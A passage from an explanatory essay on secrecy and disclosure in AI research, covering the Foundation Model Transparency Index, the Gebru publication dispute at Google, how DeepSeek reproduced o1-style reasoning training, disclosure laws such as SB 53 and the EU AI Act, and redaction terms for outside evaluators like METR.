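This is the average squared distance between the representations of the two states in a pair. A further condition stops the model from giving every state the same representation. Balestriero and LeCun proved that if this problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, separately trained models will learn representations that differ only by a rotation. They wrote in their abstract that this happens whenever the pairs are "two observations of one scene".

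Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objected to that last step. In the idealised model, every observation reveals the state exactly, so two observations of one scene have the same state (z = z′), and the distance is zero for any h. Every representation that meets the further condition is therefore a solution, and two models can learn unrelated ones unless k is so large that they cannot differ.

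Li is right about this case, as a reader can confirm from the formula. The theorem still holds, because it also allows pairs that link different states, and Li accepts that the experiments are evidence about which pairs work better. Balestriero and LeCun had acknowledged that real captions don't fit the model, since a caption describes only part of a photograph, but they claimed more in their summary than they had proved. Li, at a university in Shenzhen, could find the gap because Balestriero and LeCun had published their assumptions and proof.

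Few companies disclose this much about their commercial models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, measures what companies make public about their main model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each piece of information it discloses adequately. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the indicators cover how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. One is whether the company discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

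| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, an open project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise six months later and asked the companies to submit reports. In response, many companies disclosed information for the first time, which explains part of the rise.

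*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that transparency then declined, and that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's from 55 to 18. But the fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also added four companies, all with low scores, while some of the previous year's best performers dropped out. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to about 49.

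The index is also an imperfect guide to whether a company publishes its research. A disclosure about wages counts as much as one about training compute. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, complained in 2023 that the index rewarded the kind of product documentation companies write and gave too little credit to open research projects. According to *Do know about the AI transparency index*, a blog post on the results, DeepSeek scored only 32 in 2025, even though it published its weights and an influential paper on its R1 model.

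IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and still sell AI models. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may care a great deal about where training data came from, and it doesn't compete to build the most capable models. Its example is therefore better evidence that disclosure is practical than that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much without losing their lead. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and that the industry has no strong incentive either way.

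### Publication review and criticism

A company that checks papers for trade secrets can use the same process to stop criticism of its products. Google faced this accusation in 2020, when Timnit Gebru was co-leading its Ethical AI team. That October, she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to an academic conference. It reviewed the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, training data too large for anyone to inspect, and the prejudices that models learn from that data.

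According to Gebru, managers told her in November to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all Google employees. She said they would not tell her who had objected, and that a manager would only read the criticisms aloud to her from a confidential document. Gebru replied with conditions for removing her name, and said that if Google refused them she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email that criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

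Jeff Dean gave Google's account in an email to staff, which he later made public. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but the authors had given them only a day before the conference deadline. He also said the paper didn't meet Google's standards because it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Other Google researchers disputed that these were normal standards. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked at Google's Montreal laboratory, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's supporters published internal figures which suggested that reviewers often approved papers with a day's notice or less. Dean may have been right that the paper was one-sided, but authors can usually add missing references, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

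Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis and the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A senior manager who reviewed a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they should not hide real challenges. The authors later removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. In another paper, researchers softened a statement about mistakes in Google Translate.

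Four Google researchers, including Gebru's co-lead Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with important studies of the harm technology can do. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That figure shows that Google permitted much research on the subject, but it does not measure how many papers the company had changed or stopped.

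Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. Later that year, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued more broadly in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that a few companies control the computing power, data and jobs on which AI research depends. She said this control lets them limit criticism both inside the companies and in universities that rely on them.

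None of the disputed passages would have given a competitor a valuable method, and the same is true of the papers that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked more recently. A company may reasonably insist on accuracy in work that carries its name, but it has a conflict of interest when the work concerns its own products. *Stochastic Parrots* relied on public sources, so its outside co-authors could publish it whatever Google decided. But nobody outside Google can do a study of YouTube's recommendations that needs the company's internal data.

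## How long secrets last, and whether safety findings can be kept apart from them

A company gains from withholding a method only until its rivals find the method some other way. Outsiders can rarely tell how long that takes, but the dates are clear in one important case. OpenAI withheld the training method behind its o1 model, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a method with similar results about four months later.

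### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. In its launch post, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and included graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to reason. It didn't explain the training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

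| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking without publishing its training method | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | 130 |
| 24 January 2025 | Researchers at Berkeley release TinyZero, a small reproduction | 134 |
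| 18 March 2025 | ByteDance and Tsinghua University publish DAPO, a larger reproduction with code and data | 187 |

DeepSeek's method uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts with positive A, without anyone having to supply examples of good reasoning. On a difficult American mathematics contest, this training raised the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for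 OpenAI's full o1.

DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so reproducing its results still took work. TinyZero applied the method to a simple number game for less than $30. The DAPO team (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried it on a model with 32 billion parameters and reached only 30% on the mathematics contest, where DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. After making several changes, they reached 50%.

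Some of the small reproductions are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Many used Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one of these improved by 21 points on a mathematics test even when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones.

People at OpenAI gave two explanations of how DeepSeek had caught up. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had evidence of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Both explanations may be true. Training on OpenAI's outputs could have improved the model that DeepSeek started from. But DeepSeek could not have copied o1's full reasoning, because users never saw it, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did not require it.

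The 130 days began when OpenAI launched a product. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q\*, and later described it as the forerunner of o1. If that is right, the secret lasted about 14 months, most of which passed before competitors could see the result. Google released its own reasoning model within 98 days of that launch, without a published method to follow. But universities learned how to train one mainly because DeepSeek published its method, so OpenAI's secrecy probably delayed academics more than it delayed Google.

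One case cannot show how long secrets typically last. The method in this case turned out to be simple, and histories of leaked secrets leave out the ones that never leak. OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's parameter count. But older evidence from other industries points to a similar range. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American firms, found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

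### How methods leak

Often the most useful thing a competitor learns is that a method works at all. Before OpenAI released o1, a lab that spent heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning risked getting nothing for it. Afterwards, it knew that a solution existed and roughly where to look. No company can hide that its method works once it sells the product.

Researchers also take what they know to new employers. California has refused to enforce almost all non-compete agreements since 1872, so a researcher can leave one lab in San Francisco and join another the next day. In 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Trapit Bansal, whom OpenAI credits as a foundational contributor to o1. British law gives employees less protection from non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year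 for some staff in London and paid them during that time.

Trade-secret law protects files and specific confidential information much better than it protects ideas in someone's head. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI supercomputers. Elon Musk's company xAI had less success when it sued OpenAI in 2025 for allegedly poaching its employees to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed the first complaint because it described misconduct by the employees and not by OpenAI, but let xAI amend it. American law also explicitly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so OpenAI could not have sued DeepSeek just for working out how to train a reasoning model.

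Distillation can pass on an ability without revealing the method that produced it. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained an open model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the new model beat o1-preview on contest mathematics. AI companies' terms of service forbid competitors to do this, but these are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

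### What the open-weight lag measures

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the most common estimate of how far ahead the leading companies are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well as each major open-weight model, on an index combining many benchmarks, to the open-weight model's own release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

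Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models may therefore be better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar work.

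These figures don't measure how long secrets last. A Chinese lab may understand a method perfectly and still trail by months because it has fewer chips, which makes the gap longer than the secret lasted. Distillation can make the gap shorter, because it lets a lab match a model's scores while the training method remains unknown. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. And some advantages don't depend on secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs may pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users, which a lab with few users could not do even if it knew the full method.

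Other researchers can't necessarily learn how to build a model from its published weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### What a lead is worth

Even a short lead has some value. Suppose discoveries halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every h months. A lab whose methods are t months out of date then needs 2^(t/h) times as much compute as the leader to reach the same level. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated h at 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14, using more than 200 evaluations of models released between 2012 and 2023.

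| Halving time, h | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 8 months | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| 5 months | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| 4 months (hypothetical) | 1.68 | 2.83 |

With h = 8, a rival six months behind would have to spend about $1.68 billion on compute to match a training run that cost the leader $1 billion. A rival three months behind would have to spend an extra $300 million. These figures are an upper bound on what a company usually gains from withholding papers for that long, since they assume the rival misses every advance anyone makes in that time. One lab's papers contain only part of the field's progress. If they accounted for a tenth of it, a six-month delay like Google DeepMind's embargo would multiply the rival's compute cost by 2^(0.1 × 6/8), or about 1.05.

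That bound can fail for a rare breakthrough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the same period and concluded that most of the gain came from one change, the move from older networks to the Transformer. They also found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so no single value of h fits both small and large models. A company that could recognise a comparable breakthrough in advance would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, but most papers are worth far less than the average rate suggests.

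Progress may also be faster now than in the years that Ho and colleagues studied. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, repeats a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some of that speedup may come from bigger computers, so it is not a new measurement of h. If h had also halved, a six-month lead would be worth nearly a factor of three (last row of the table), but rivals whose research had sped up would also rediscover the method sooner.

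### What the law requires companies to disclose

California and the European Union have tried to make companies disclose risks without giving up their trade secrets. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
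|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | A summary of the training data and, under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
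| What officials see | Reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Technical documentation on request and, under the Code, a full safety report on each model with systemic risk |
| What companies may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
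| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither the EU's law nor California's makes a company publish its training methods. But the EU's AI Office can request a model's architecture, parameter count, training process and compute, which are much the same details OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Officials must keep them confidential. In California, a company decides what to redact. It must describe the kind of information it removed, give its reason where possible, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

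Enforcement is new in both California and the EU. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with this reading of the framework. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

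### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies sometimes withhold safety information when no trade secret is at stake, as Google did before these laws took effect. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. They also complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in testing.

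Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers had included the UK's AI Security Institute. It had earlier said that it would publish a detailed report with the final version, since the March release was a preview. Competition does not seem to have been the reason for withholding the information, because Google published it after rivals had been using the model for three months, and naming a government tester would not have helped anyone train a model.

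SB 53 now leaves less room for this kind of delay. A company must publish its report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others, and a public preview would probably count. Companies could still dispute which models are covered. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Another way to separate safety findings from a company's secrets is to let outside evaluators examine the secrets and tell the public only their conclusions about risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company should not edit the main findings that evaluators publish, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days.

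Two people with knowledge of the talks said that, until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic privately wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, because they feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from evaluating two labs at once. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that its established evaluators chose what to publish, but that it kept a right to sign off reports by new ones.

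Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as examples of information too commercially sensitive to make public. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

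METR's first major report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and was a severe test of them. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because people may lose control of a process that moves too fast. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

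Safety findings about how fast Anthropic's research is moving overlap with its trade secrets. To check the pace, an outsider needs to know what the company has achieved and how, which a competitor also wants to know. A test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon is different, because the company can publish the result without explaining how it trained the model.

Even so, the company could have told the public more without revealing any method. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and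 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has therefore been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in November, White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

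The labs have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Every evaluator with deep access is another place where secrets can leak, and the most capable labs would lose the most from a leak.

But redaction also has a downside for safety. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdict. Cotra says that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Outside scientists need the evidence to form their own views, and without it nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from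 a friendly one. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, but under the current terms, the company with the most to gain from a redaction also decides whether it is justified.
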